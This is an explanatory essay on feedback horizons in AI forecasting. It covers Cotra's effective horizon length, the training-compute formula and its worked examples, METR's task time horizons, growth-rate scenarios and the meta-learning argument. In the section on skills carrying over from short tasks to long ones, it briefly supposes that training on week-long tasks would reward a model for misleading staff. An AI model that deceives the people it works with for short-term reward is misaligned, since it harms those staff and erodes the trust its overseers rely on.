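# How long a feedback loop does transformative work need? Science, management and AI research

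## What is a feedback horizon, and why does it matter for AI forecasts?

A feedback horizon is the time between an action and the information that shows how well it worked. Someone balancing a broom on one end finds out in less than a second whether their last hand movement helped. Someone running a company may wait months or years to find out whether a decision was good, and by then much else will have changed. *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue between the forecasters Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, uses this contrast to illustrate the "horizon length hypothesis", the idea that the longer a task's feedback loops are, the harder it is for an AI system to become good at it. If the hypothesis is right, developers need much more computation to produce a competent AI manager than a competent AI broom-balancer.

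Forecasters care about the feedback horizon because much of the work that could change the economy most, including experimental science, medicine and management, has slow feedback. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) defines this as a roughly tenfold rise in the rate of economic growth. *Forecasting transformative AI* (Karnofsky) focuses on one route to it, systems that can do essentially all the human work behind scientific and technological progress. If a model can learn such work only from its eventual results, transformative AI will cost more and probably come later than if practice with quick feedback is enough.

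### How a model learns from feedback

Current AI models are neural networks, programs with a very large number of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters by trial and error. In Karnofsky's example, a developer teaches a network to tell dogs from cats by feeding it a million labelled photographs. After each one, a training algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right answer more likely on similar pictures. Each labelled photograph is a data point, a unit of experience that yields one signal about how well the model did.

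Many tasks give no feedback on individual steps. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, such as playing a game of chess or writing a program and running its tests, that ends in an outcome that can be learned from. A chess program that learns only from wins and losses gets one signal per game, however many moves the game took.

Researchers measure training computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. The totals are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is three orders of magnitude bigger than one of 10<sup>23</sup>. Karnofsky says the total depends on the size of the model, since a bigger network does more arithmetic every time it runs, and on how long the model must run for each try. For the same model, a million tries at a task that takes an hour of thought need 3,600 times as much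 computation as a million tries at a task that takes a second.

### Effective horizon length in Cotra's report

Cotra's report estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, using the human brain and other biological quantities as reference points. It then projected when that much computation might become affordable.

For this, Cotra uses the subjective second, a unit of experience that does not depend on hardware speed. It is the amount of model running that corresponds to one second of human thought or experience. The conversion is rough. People speak about 2.5 words a second in conversation and read about 4, so a model that processes one token (a word or part of a word) per pass through its network needs a few passes to match a second of human speech or reading. Human reaction times suggest 4 to 10 passes. Cotra uses a range of 0.1 to 10.

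Effective horizon length is the average amount of experience, in subjective seconds, needed to tell whether a small change made a model better or worse. Suppose a developer changes a few parameters. If the model's job is to predict the next word of a text, every word it reads tests a prediction, so very little experience may be enough to tell whether the change helped. If the only signal is a company's profit at the end of a year, and the model has to run all year to produce it, finding out takes at least a subjective year.

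The effective horizon can be much shorter than an episode. Cotra gives the example of a model that answers customer service calls. A cautious estimate of its horizon is the length of a call, a few minutes, but Cotra guesses that it is much shorter. Much of what the model has to learn is idiomatic English, where the horizon is closer to a single token, and the right reply often depends only on what the customer has just said. The horizon can also be longer than an episode. Where profit depends mostly on luck, one year's profit is not enough to tell whether a small change in the manager's judgment helped, so the developer would have to average over many years of experience.

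Cotra was less certain about this input than about any other in the report's main estimates. She considered everything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible, and across that range the median estimate of training compute runs from about 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>38</sup> FLOP. Karnofsky illustrates the upper part of the range with a model ten times the size of a human brain, trained on tries that each take days, weeks or months of intensive thinking. Training it would have cost around a million trillion dollars at the prices of the time, far more than all the wealth in the world. According to Karnofsky, the report's technical reviewers found its treatment of task type the most contentious part, and some thought it assumed far too much expensive, long-horizon training.

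### Model time, calendar time and task length

Discussions of "long-horizon" AI often confuse three quantities. The first is how long a model must run before it gets a training signal, which Cotra measures in subjective seconds. The second is how much calendar time passes before the result arrives. The third is how long the task takes a skilled person.

Task length, calendar delay and the model's subjective computation time can differ greatly in a drug trial. Suppose an AI model, running at human speed, designs a trial in one hour, and a team of clinicians and statisticians would have needed two months for the same design. The trial itself takes years, but the model does not have to run while the patients take the drug. Its developer can store a record of the design and use the computers for something else. The task length is two months and the calendar delay is years, but the model has used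 only one subjective hour of computation when the outcome comes in.

A model that learns to manage a company inside a simulation, running at a thousand times human speed, gets through a subjective year in just under nine hours. This makes the calendar delay trivial, but the training still takes a lot of computation. A year contains 8,760 hours, so each episode uses 8,760 times as much computation as the same model used on the drug trial. Cotra expected long-horizon training to need something like this, with the developer running the model at thousands of passes per second so that training wouldn't take too long. Such speed helps only if the environment can speed up too, as a simulated market can but patients' recovery in a drug trial can't.

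The best-known measurements of AI agents, by the evaluation group METR, are based on task length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the "50% time horizon", the time people typically take to do tasks that a given AI model completes with a 50% success rate. To estimate how long tasks take people, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of the successful attempts. David Rein, a METR researcher, gives examples in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Picking out the file that probably holds a password takes a person seconds. Writing a short script to process a small data file takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes, and repairing a neural network with scrambled internal representations takes a machine learning engineer about eight hours.

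In early 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). This means that the model should succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 12 hours. It does not mean that the model works for 12 hours or can learn from results that arrive 12 hours later. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task set used. METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), added tasks that would take people far longer and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains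 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Even as a measure of difficulty for AI, the time a task takes people is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

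The kind of task is a bigger limitation for studying slow feedback. METR designed the tasks in its earlier suite to be self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check. Rein gives this ease of checking as one reason for the focus on software. An agent may have to take many steps, each depending on the last, but its work can be scored as soon as it finishes. A 12-hour result is therefore good evidence that a model can keep a long piece of work on course, but only weak evidence about how it would do when nobody can tell for a year whether the result was any good. METR also reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance is substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when it is scored automatically.

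A long task also doesn't necessarily require training on long episodes. In Karnofsky's example, a model might get a million tries at adding a good next sentence to a half-finished essay, then write whole essays by repeating that step, without ever having trained on writing a whole essay. Measurements of task length can't establish whether research or management can be broken up in the same way.

### Three costs of slow feedback

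Slow feedback can use a lot of computation, limit the number of episodes available, or take a lot of calendar time, and fixing one of these problems may not help with the others.

When the model has to keep working until the outcome, the problem is compute per episode. In a large software project, for example, the model makes thousands of decisions before anyone can test the finished program, and each decision uses compute. But the project needs no patients or customers, so a developer can run as many copies of it as the budget allows. Cheaper chips and more efficient models directly reduce the cost of each run.

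Other kinds of work offer too few episodes to learn from. Training by trial and error usually takes a huge number of tries, and the world does not contain a million comparable company turnarounds or drug programmes. More computing power can't supply them unless someone can build a simulation good enough to stand in for the real thing. Karnofsky lists this as one reason Cotra's forecast could turn out too early, since developers may find it prohibitively difficult to give a model enough tries at the task that matters. A related difficulty already affects reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. It has brought large gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction, according to Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology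 Review.

Calendar delay remains even when episodes are plentiful and computation is unlimited. Ten thousand two-year trials started on the same day would yield ten thousand outcomes, but only after two years. The delay is longer when each experiment depends on the one before. A programme that needs five two-year trials in sequence takes ten years, even if an AI system does all the thinking between them in an afternoon.

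Most real work has some mixture of these problems. Drug development takes a lot of calendar time but little model computation while a trial runs. A chief executive makes few large decisions in a career, and luck and circumstance make it hard to judge each one by its result. Machine learning experiments run on computers, so a slow experiment often uses a lot of computation too.

Cotra's estimate is mainly about computation. As Karnofsky points out, it assumes that transformative AI will probably follow once someone can pay for the necessary training. A short effective horizon would make that training much cheaper, but it would not by itself provide more outcomes to learn from or make laboratory experiments finish sooner.

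## How far does the assumed horizon move the estimate of training compute?

In Cotra's model, training compute is proportional to effective horizon length, so her median estimates for short and long horizons differ by about seven orders of magnitude. At the rate AI training compute grew in the first half of the 2020s, developers would need about seven years to increase it by that factor.

### Cotra's formula

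Cotra calculates the computation for a training run as follows:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P<sup>α</sup>

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, and P is the number of parameters. The model needs K × P<sup>α</sup> data points, each one horizon long. Multiplying this number by H gives the total experience in subjective seconds, and multiplying that by F gives the total number of FLOP.

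Cotra bases F on the human brain, which she puts at roughly 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. She assumes that a transformative model would need about ten times as much, 10<sup>16</sup>, because the neural networks of 2020 seemed somewhat less sophisticated than brains. Each parameter in an ordinary network takes part in between 1 and 100 operations per pass. Combining this with her range for the number of passes, she settles on about 30 FLOP per parameter per subjective second. Dividing F by this figure gives a P of around 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters, slightly fewer than the synapses in a human brain.

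K and α describe how the amount of data needed grows with model size. Cotra treats both as uncertain, but in a worked example she uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. With these values, a model with ten times as many parameters needs about 6.3 times as many data points. It also does ten times as much arithmetic in each subjective second, so training takes about 63 times as much computation.

### A worked example

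In 2020 nobody had trained a model to pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person can. Doing so would be an example of meta-learning, which means training a model to be good at learning new skills by itself. Cotra used the formula to check whether cost could explain why nobody had done it.

A typical person needs several hours to learn to play a new game well, and Cotra assumed a horizon of one subjective hour, so H = 3,600. She guessed that the model would have to be larger than a bee's brain but could be smaller than a mouse's, with F = 10<sup>11</sup> and about 3 billion parameters. It then needs 1,700 × (3 × 10<sup>9</sup>)<sup>0.8</sup>, or about 65 billion, data points. Each is an hour long, so they add up to over seven million years of play. Training therefore takes 10<sup>11</sup> × 3,600 × 6.5 × 10<sup>10</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

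(Cotra's printed calculation has 10<sup>11</sup> in the place of P. That looks like a slip, since it would give about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and her result matches the 3 billion parameters she states just before.)

At 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per dollar, a price Cotra called optimistic for 2020, the run would have cost $200 million. The skill has little commercial value, so she wasn't surprised that nobody had paid for the run. With everything else unchanged, it would cost about $65,000 if the horizon were one second and about $2 trillion if the horizon were one year.

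### Short, medium and long horizons

Cotra divided the possible values of H for a transformative model into three hypotheses, each covering three orders of magnitude. Within each hypothesis, she gave every factor of ten the same probability.

| Hypothesis | Range of H, in subjective time | Middle of the range | Median training compute | Cotra's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1 to 1,000 seconds (17 minutes) | 32 seconds | about 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP | 20% |
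| Medium horizon | 1,000 to 10<sup>6</sup> seconds (12 days) | 8.8 hours | about 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP | 30% |
| Long horizon | 10<sup>6</sup> to 10<sup>9</sup> seconds (32 years) | 1 year | about 10<sup>38</sup> FLOP | 15% |

The bottom of the scale is close to the shortest horizons in machine learning at the time. The top is longer than our ancestors took to grow up and have children. Cotra used this comparison because she thought evolution might indicate how long the horizon for meta-learning has to be. She assigned the remaining 35% of her probability to other ways of estimating the requirement, such as the computation done by all animal brains over evolutionary history, and to the possibility that every estimate was too low.

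The compute figures are medians of wide distributions, because Cotra was also unsure how large the model would be and how much data it would need. Putting central values into the formula therefore doesn't reproduce them. With F = 10<sup>16</sup>, P = 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> and the K and α from the video-game example, a one-year horizon gives 2 × 10<sup>38</sup> FLOP, twice the long-horizon median. A 32-second horizon gives 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP, twenty times the short-horizon median.

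The size of the gap is also uncertain, and seven orders of magnitude, which comes from Cotra's own rounded medians, is at the high end. Changing only H, from 32 seconds to a year, multiplies the compute by a million, or six orders. A 2022 summary of Cotra's model by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives medians of about 10<sup>32</sup> and 10<sup>37</sup>, which are five orders apart.

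Even in 2020, Cotra could roughly check some of the lowest estimates. She reasoned that if a training run companies could already afford were enough for transformative AI, someone would probably have done it, or at least made a lot of money from something close to it. She therefore ruled out anything below 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and reduced the probability of values up to 10<sup>27</sup>. This removed about 10% of the short-horizon distribution and barely changed the medium and long ones.

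### Averaging over a mixture of horizons

A model that does valuable work will need skills with different horizons. Cotra's example is the strategy game StarCraft, where players use their reflexes constantly, make tactical choices several times a game, and follow a strategy over the whole game. H in the formula is then the average horizon over all the data points.

Long data points dominate this average even when they are rare. If 99% of the data points take one second and 1% take a year, the average is about 3.7 days, nearly all of it from the 1%, and the run falls into Cotra's medium range. For the average to fall to 17 minutes, the top of the short range, only about one data point in 30,000 could take a year.

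*Beyond The Last Horizon*, by the AI Futures Project forecasters who wrote the AI 2027 scenario, gives a rough guess that developers devote perhaps 90% of training to predicting the next token, 9% to simple coding problems and short essays, and 1% to everything else. By Cotra's arithmetic, the average horizon depends almost entirely on what is in that last 1%.

Cotra also tried a model in which practice at short timescales partly carries over to longer ones, so each longer timescale needs fewer examples. The timescales increase tenfold at each step, from one second to a billion seconds. A fixed share q of the data goes to the shortest timescale, the same share of what is left goes to the next, and so on. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if q is 80% and 4.4 years if q is 20%.

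The result is so sensitive because each step up the scale makes the data points ten times longer and multiplies their number by 1 − q. At q = 80%, each timescale has a fifth as many data points as the one before, so it uses twice as much computation. Only about one data point in two million is left at the top of the scale, but these 32-year data points still account for more than half of the total computation. At q = 90%, the two effects cancel, and the effective horizon drops to about nine seconds.

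Nobody knew the value of q, or whether it made sense to divide a network's learning this way. Cotra began her investigation thinking that a small share of long-horizon data, 1% or 10%, would account for most of the training compute, and ended it unsure. Some researchers she spoke to expected almost all of the compute to go into learning to predict what happens next, which has a very short horizon. She thought differing intuitions on this point were an important reason people disagreed about when transformative AI would arrive.

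The size of the human genome is another basis for guessing how much long-horizon learning a model needs. The genome contains about 750 million bytes, far fewer than the 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters of Cotra's transformative model. If the part of the model that needs year-long feedback is only as complex as the genome, the model needs far fewer long data points. Cotra's median for this case is about 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP, less than for the medium-horizon hypothesis, even though the horizon is between 1 and 32 years. She gave this case a probability of 10%.

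### Is the horizon really a multiplier?

*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) reports an experiment on how the amount of data needed grows with the horizon. The task requires no long-term thinking. At each step, a network classifies a handwritten digit and gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The researchers then made this feedback harder to use by lengthening the horizon, which they varied from 1 to 256 steps. At a horizon of 1, the training algorithm scores each answer only by its own reward. At longer horizons, it also counts the rewards for later digits, giving less weight to more distant ones. The answer doesn't affect those later rewards, so they only add noise. For each horizon, the researchers counted how many digits networks of different sizes had to see before getting 99% right.

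The number of digits needed was roughly a + b × h, a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon h, as the researchers' theory predicts. Each training update is a noisy estimate of how to adjust the parameters. Some of the noise comes from the task itself and is present at any horizon. The rest comes from giving answers credit for unrelated rewards, and it grows with the number of steps the algorithm looks ahead. Averaging out twice the variance takes twice as many examples. The fit was worse for short horizons and larger networks. At the very shortest horizons, the networks needed slightly fewer digits as the horizon grew, and the researchers suspected that their training settings caused this.

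Suppose the fixed part of the data requirement is 100 times as large as the amount each step of horizon adds. Going from a horizon of 1 to 10 then raises the requirement from 101 units to 110, an increase of 9%. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 raises it from 1,100 to 10,100, about ninefold. The requirement grows roughly in proportion to the horizon only once the fixed part is negligible, and Hilton and colleagues say it is unclear whether this happens for any realistic task.

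This is consistent with Cotra's formula, because her effective horizon covers noise and the rarity of rewards as well as delay. But it means that if feedback comes a thousand times later, training may need much less than a thousand times as much compute.

The experiment is very different from management or science. Its horizons span a factor of 256, whereas Cotra's three ranges together span a factor of a billion. Each digit is independent of the one before, so the network never has to explore, and its choices don't affect what it sees next. It also gets a reward at every step. In work where useful feedback is rare as well as late, training could take more compute than this experiment suggests.

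Hilton and colleagues found that a network of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2 as on the digit task with a horizon of 1. They think a longer horizon could explain much of the difference. The two tasks also differ in other ways, but the result makes it easier to believe that H can vary by several orders of magnitude.

The exponent α is a smaller concern. Hilton and colleagues could not measure it precisely, but they cite a careful measurement for language models that implies a value of about 1, whereas Cotra's example uses 0.8. If two forecasters agree on how much data a model with 10<sup>11</sup> parameters needs, but one uses 0.8 and the other uses 1, their estimates for a model with 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters will differ by about a factor of five.

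A more basic problem is that some tasks may have no reliable formula for training compute. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that an agent's average score does not extrapolate well to larger training runs, though a rating similar to the Elo system in chess does. It argues against the existence of scaling laws for arbitrary environments. A developer who wanted to train an AI manager in a simulated company would have to find out whether progress there is predictable before relying on any estimate of the compute needed.

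### From orders of magnitude to years

A gap in required compute matters less for forecasts the faster developers can close it. Forecasters usually measure developers' progress in effective compute, the amount of computation in a training run multiplied by how efficiently current methods use it. If a new algorithm gets the same result with a third of the computation, effective compute triples on the same hardware.

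In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander examines why Cotra's forecast, with a median around 2050, now seems too late. Cotra, and Tom Davidson in a 2023 successor to her model, assumed that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year. Alexander cites Epoch AI figures that put actual growth at 10.7-fold. The largest error was in algorithmic progress, which was about 200% a year rather than the assumed 30%. Cotra had based her estimate mainly on one image-recognition paper, and had said that she spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

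The number of years compute takes to grow by seven orders of magnitude is 7 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor. That is 12.6 years at 3.6-fold growth and 6.8 years at 10.7-fold growth. The table below applies the same calculation to each of Cotra's medians, starting from 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, roughly what the largest training runs used in 2020.

| Hypothesis | Median training compute | Years from 2020 at 3.6-fold growth | Years from 2020 at 10.7-fold growth |
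|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP | 14.4 | 7.8 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP | 20.6 | 11.1 |
| Long horizon | 10<sup>38</sup> FLOP | 27.0 | 14.6 |

Counting from mid-2020, training compute growing at the faster rate reaches the short-horizon median in 2028 and the long-horizon median in 2035. If the gap between the medians is really six orders of magnitude, compute takes 10.8 years to cross it at the slower rate and 5.8 years at the faster one.

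These figures assume constant growth, which can't last if it depends on companies spending several times more each year. According to Epoch AI, Cotra capped spending on a single training run at 1% of the GDP of the largest country and expected hardware prices to level off eventually. If physical computation stopped growing and only efficiency kept tripling each year, seven orders of magnitude would take almost 15 years. A slowdown would affect the long-horizon date most, because that date requires growth to continue for longest.

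Growth may also have sped up. In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict held-out text from its own code after pretraining, when a model learns from a very large body of data. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should use this kind of measurement to compare their progress. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the prediction error has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This is a good reason not to treat 10.7-fold as a ceiling, but it does not mean that effective compute is growing seven times faster. To work out that rate, one would need to know how much extra computation the older methods would have needed to reach the same error.

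### Did the horizon matter less than algorithmic progress?

Alexander goes further and argues in Astral Codex Ten that the choice of horizon made little difference. He writes that the forecast had to cover about twelve orders of magnitude, so the differences between horizons matter very little compared with algorithmic progress, which compounds every year. He also points out that the highest and lowest of Cotra's estimates roughly cancel, so keeping only the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result.

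The point about cancelling seems right for the central forecast. The medium-horizon median is near the middle of Cotra's overall distribution, so removing both the short- and long-horizon estimates leaves the middle about where it was. But this only shows that her average was not very sensitive to the extremes. Someone convinced that the horizon was short, or that it was long, would still have to move their estimate far from that average.

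The claim that the differences hardly register is harder to accept, since seven orders of magnitude is more than half of twelve. Alexander reports that putting Epoch's growth figures into Davidson's model moves its date for artificial general intelligence from 2043 to 2030, a change of 13 years. Going from a short horizon to a long one adds 12.6 years at the growth rate Cotra and Davidson assumed, and 6.8 years at the faster rate. Correcting the growth rate therefore roughly halves the horizon's effect in calendar time, but an uncertainty of seven years is still large when the central date is only a few years away.

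Algorithmic progress explains why the forecast was wrong, but not how much the horizon could move it. Cotra gave the horizon a very wide distribution, so almost any answer would have fallen within her range, but she entered the growth rates as single numbers. Alexander quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who had criticised the model for using single growth rates and thought this made the forecast overconfident.

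Alexander also uses METR's measurements to judge the horizon itself. He concludes that the "seconds" estimate is ruled out, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are progressing through tasks that take hours. His argument treats task length as if it were a training horizon. Under Cotra's short-horizon hypothesis, a model trained mostly on feedback that takes seconds or minutes might well be able to do tasks that take people weeks. If systems that learned mainly from quick feedback can now do 12-hour tasks, that is some evidence for the hypothesis. AI Futures Project also puts Cotra's horizon and METR's side by side, but acknowledges in a footnote that Cotra's definition is somewhat different.

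Alexander's argument against the "years" estimate has the same difficulty. He says that most human projects take less than a year or can be split into parts that do, and that a chain of employees who each stay for under a year can do valuable work. This is a reason to think that an AI system doesn't need to carry out year-long tasks alone, but it doesn't show how much slow feedback the system would need in training to become good at its part.

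### How close are today's training runs?

The largest known training run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, according to Epoch AI. This is more than twenty times what Cotra's video-game model would have needed. The short-horizon median is 20,000 times larger, but that overstates the gap because Cotra's estimates are for 2020 methods. If methods became three times as efficient each year between mid-2020 and mid-2025, when xAI released the model, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP with 2020 methods. The short-horizon median is roughly 80 times larger than that, and the long-horizon median almost a billion times larger.

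Epoch AI also finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. This is faster than the 3.6-fold growth in physical computation behind the 10.7-fold figure, which takes companies' plans for the next few years into account as well as past data. If the fivefold growth and the threefold efficiency gains continued after Grok 4, the largest run at the end of 2026 would be worth about 7 × 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP in 2020 terms, or 70% of the short-horizon median.

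That is an extrapolation, and developers have not always built the biggest model they could. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that each GPT model before GPT-5 was about two orders of magnitude larger than the last. GPT-5 would have needed 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP of pretraining to continue that pattern, but OpenAI did not pretrain it at that scale.

The hardware for larger runs exists. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do about 70 GPT-4-sized training runs in the 90 to 100 days that the original took. GPT-4 used about 2 or 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so a single run using the whole site for that long would be three or four times the size of Grok 4's. Lee expects another Microsoft site, in Wisconsin, to have about ten times Atlanta's capacity by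 the end of 2027.

Developers may therefore pass 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP, in 2020 terms, within about a year. If they do so without producing transformative AI, the short-horizon hypothesis will become less likely, but not by much, because half of its distribution lies above that point. The long-horizon median would still be seven orders of magnitude higher.

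## Must an AI be trained on feedback that takes months or years?

In 2020, Cotra took horizons of months or years seriously mainly because she thought a transformative model would need to learn unfamiliar things as efficiently as people do. She thought developers might have to use very slow feedback to train this ability. Two years later, she had concluded that the first transformative models probably wouldn't need it, because speeding up AI research might be enough to make them transformative. AI models can now complete some software projects that would take a person weeks, but it is much less clear whether they can pick up lasting new skills on the job.

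### The argument from learning and evolution

Cotra began by asking what a model would have to do to raise economic growth tenfold. It could take over a large share of existing jobs, or it could speed up research so much that some other technology, such as atomically precise manufacturing, transformed the economy a couple of years later. Either way, the model would keep facing situations that its training data did not cover. A model that replaces office workers has to learn how each new employer does things. An automated scientist has to learn about discoveries made after its training, with little help from human researchers, who couldn't keep up with it.

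Neural networks trained with gradient descent, the standard algorithm, need much more experience than people do to learn a skill. Professional Dota 2 players train for a few years, whereas OpenAI Five, OpenAI's system for the game, had 7,000 subjective years of practice. DeepMind's AlphaStar had 400,000 subjective years of practice at StarCraft. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on 300 billion tokens, which Cotra equates to about 3,000 years of reading, and it was still less useful than a person in almost every job that involves language.

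Cotra suggested that people learn faster because they can reason about what an experience means. A cook who oversalts a soup may realise that the stock already contained salt, and taste the stock next time. Gradient descent applies the same simple rule to every example. Researchers had used it for decades without making it dramatically more efficient, so Cotra doubted that they would soon write a learning rule as good as a person's. She expected them to use meta-learning instead.

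Meta-learning puts one learning process inside another. In each episode, the model spends time learning something unfamiliar, such as a new game. Gradient descent then adjusts the parameters according to how well the model learned it by the end. The developer can't tell whether a small change made the model a better learner until the model has had time to learn something, so skills that take longer to learn require a longer horizon.

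To guess how long these episodes would have to be, Cotra looked at how animals came to be good learners. Bees, mice, crows and dogs can learn things their ancestors never needed. Dogs, for example, can learn over several months to guide blind people or find explosives. Cotra thought natural selection had probably shaped brains for this over hundreds of millions of generations, through their architecture, motivation and attention systems, and childhood development. A slightly better learner leaves more offspring only over a lifetime, so selection takes about a generation, typically several months or years, to favour one brain over another. Cotra therefore treated months or years as the naive default episode length for a developer who wants to produce a good learner.

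She also sketched what such training might look like. A population of agents could compete and cooperate in rich simulated worlds, with each episode lasting several subjective years. Or a model could work on a theorem or a novel for a few subjective years, which might take a few hours of real time, before a person judged the result.

The weakest step is inferring training horizons from generation times. Natural selection acts through survival and reproduction, but a developer can test a model after an hour. Cotra's own video-game example used a one-hour horizon, and by 2022 she described the naive estimate as roughly the time a person would take to learn the average skill in the training set. On that view, evolution's timescale matters only if transformative work depends on skills that take months to learn and practice at learning quicker skills doesn't carry over to them.

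The size of the genome also limits how much information evolution can have passed on. A common objection to comparisons like Cotra's is that evolution trained the human brain in advance, so a model that starts from nothing should need more data. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, replies that the genome is about 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2% codes for proteins, while a frontier model's parameters take up terabytes. (His figure for the genome is four times Cotra's, probably because he counts one DNA letter per byte and she counts four.) He concludes that evolution supplied something like the settings and goals of the learning process, and that people acquire the equivalent of a model's parameters during their own lives.

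This fits the idea behind Cotra's genome-based estimate, that only a small part of a model needs slow feedback. But Cotra was sceptical of the idea. Under her assumptions, if meta-learning needed only as many parameters as a genome has bytes, training a model to learn video games would have cost less than $3 million in 2020. People had tried various kinds of meta-learning, but nobody had produced such a model.

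### Why the horizon might be shorter

Cotra listed several reasons why work whose consequences are distant might not need delayed feedback. One is that people already know much about which actions have good results later. Small children brush their teeth because adults approve, without first having to get tooth decay. Similarly, an experienced manager could judge a plan on the day it was written, or a model could learn to imitate what good managers do. Judging work may also be a simpler skill than doing it. If so, a small model could learn to predict human judgments from a modest number of examples, then score many more attempts.

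This approach relies on slow learning that people have already done. It works to the extent that their judgment is sound, but it is hard to see how it could teach a model something no expert knows. In fields where experts seldom find out whether they were right, training on their approval may mainly reward plans that sound sensible.

Another possibility is that long decisions consist of short steps. Cotra imagines someone explaining why they sold their company. The offer was good because the company wasn't worth much. It wasn't worth much because it needed far more users, and the owner had no good ideas for getting them. A model could learn to take each step well, combine many steps to reach a decision, and then learn to produce the same decision directly. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games in a similar way, by searching through possible moves and training its network to imitate the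 result of the search.

Breaking up the reasoning doesn't make all of it easy to check, though. The owner might have to try for a year before knowing whether the company could have found more users in its market. A model that takes every step correctly can still reach a bad decision if it starts from a bad estimate.

Some skills may also carry over from short tasks to long ones. Cotra expected that a large enough model trained on increasingly long sums would eventually handle much longer ones, because the most natural way to get them all right is to learn the rules of arithmetic. This may also apply to parts of management, such as keeping track of what one has promised to whom, which is much the same job over a week as over a year. But a manager who misleads the staff may do better this week and worse next year, once the staff have lost trust. More practice on week-long tasks wouldn't correct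 this, because it would reward misleading the staff.

Cotra also pointed out that a long-range skill may be simple enough to learn from very few examples. She imagines a model that must learn to control a complicated body and gets a reward only if it then moves left for 10,000 steps. Learning to move is hard, but each data point takes one step. Learning which way to go takes 10,000 steps per data point, but there is hardly anything to learn. If N data points go to moving and M to choosing a direction, the effective horizon is

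(N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M)

With a million data points for moving and ten for choosing the direction, the average is 1.1 steps. If choosing the direction takes 10,000 data points, the average rises to about 100 steps.

OpenAI Five may be a real example of a system that succeeded at a task longer than its training horizon. Cotra puts a typical Dota game at about 20 minutes, but the system learned to play strongly with a horizon of about two minutes. Its strategy over the whole game was mediocre, and it won largely through its skill in fast combat. Whether this result applies to other work depends on how far good execution can make up for poor strategy. It could in Dota, but a company that builds the wrong product efficiently will still fail.

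Finally, some jobs have slow results without requiring long stretches of work. A venture capitalist spends much of their time on fairly separate cases, learning about one company and deciding whether to invest before moving on to the next. Law, consulting and medicine are partly like this. A model that acts only at the start, as in the drug-trial example, doesn't have to keep running until the results arrive.

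Cotra's optimistic case combines these possibilities. Developers pick work with a natural horizon of hours or days, and most of what it requires carries over from five-minute tasks. The model needs only a few long examples to learn the rest, and people do whatever it still can't. Cotra thought developers would need time to work out the necessary methods, so she found horizons of a few minutes more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020.

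### Cotra's change of mind in 2022

By 2022 Cotra thought it likely that the first transformative models would not need to learn new things very efficiently. She hadn't seen much evidence that meta-learning was starting to take less compute. Language models could pick up a translation task from a couple of examples, but they already knew both languages, and a bilingual person would have understood the task at once. EfficientZero, a game-playing system, could learn how a game worked from about two hours of play, but Cotra thought a person would need only 15 to 60 seconds to see what was going on.

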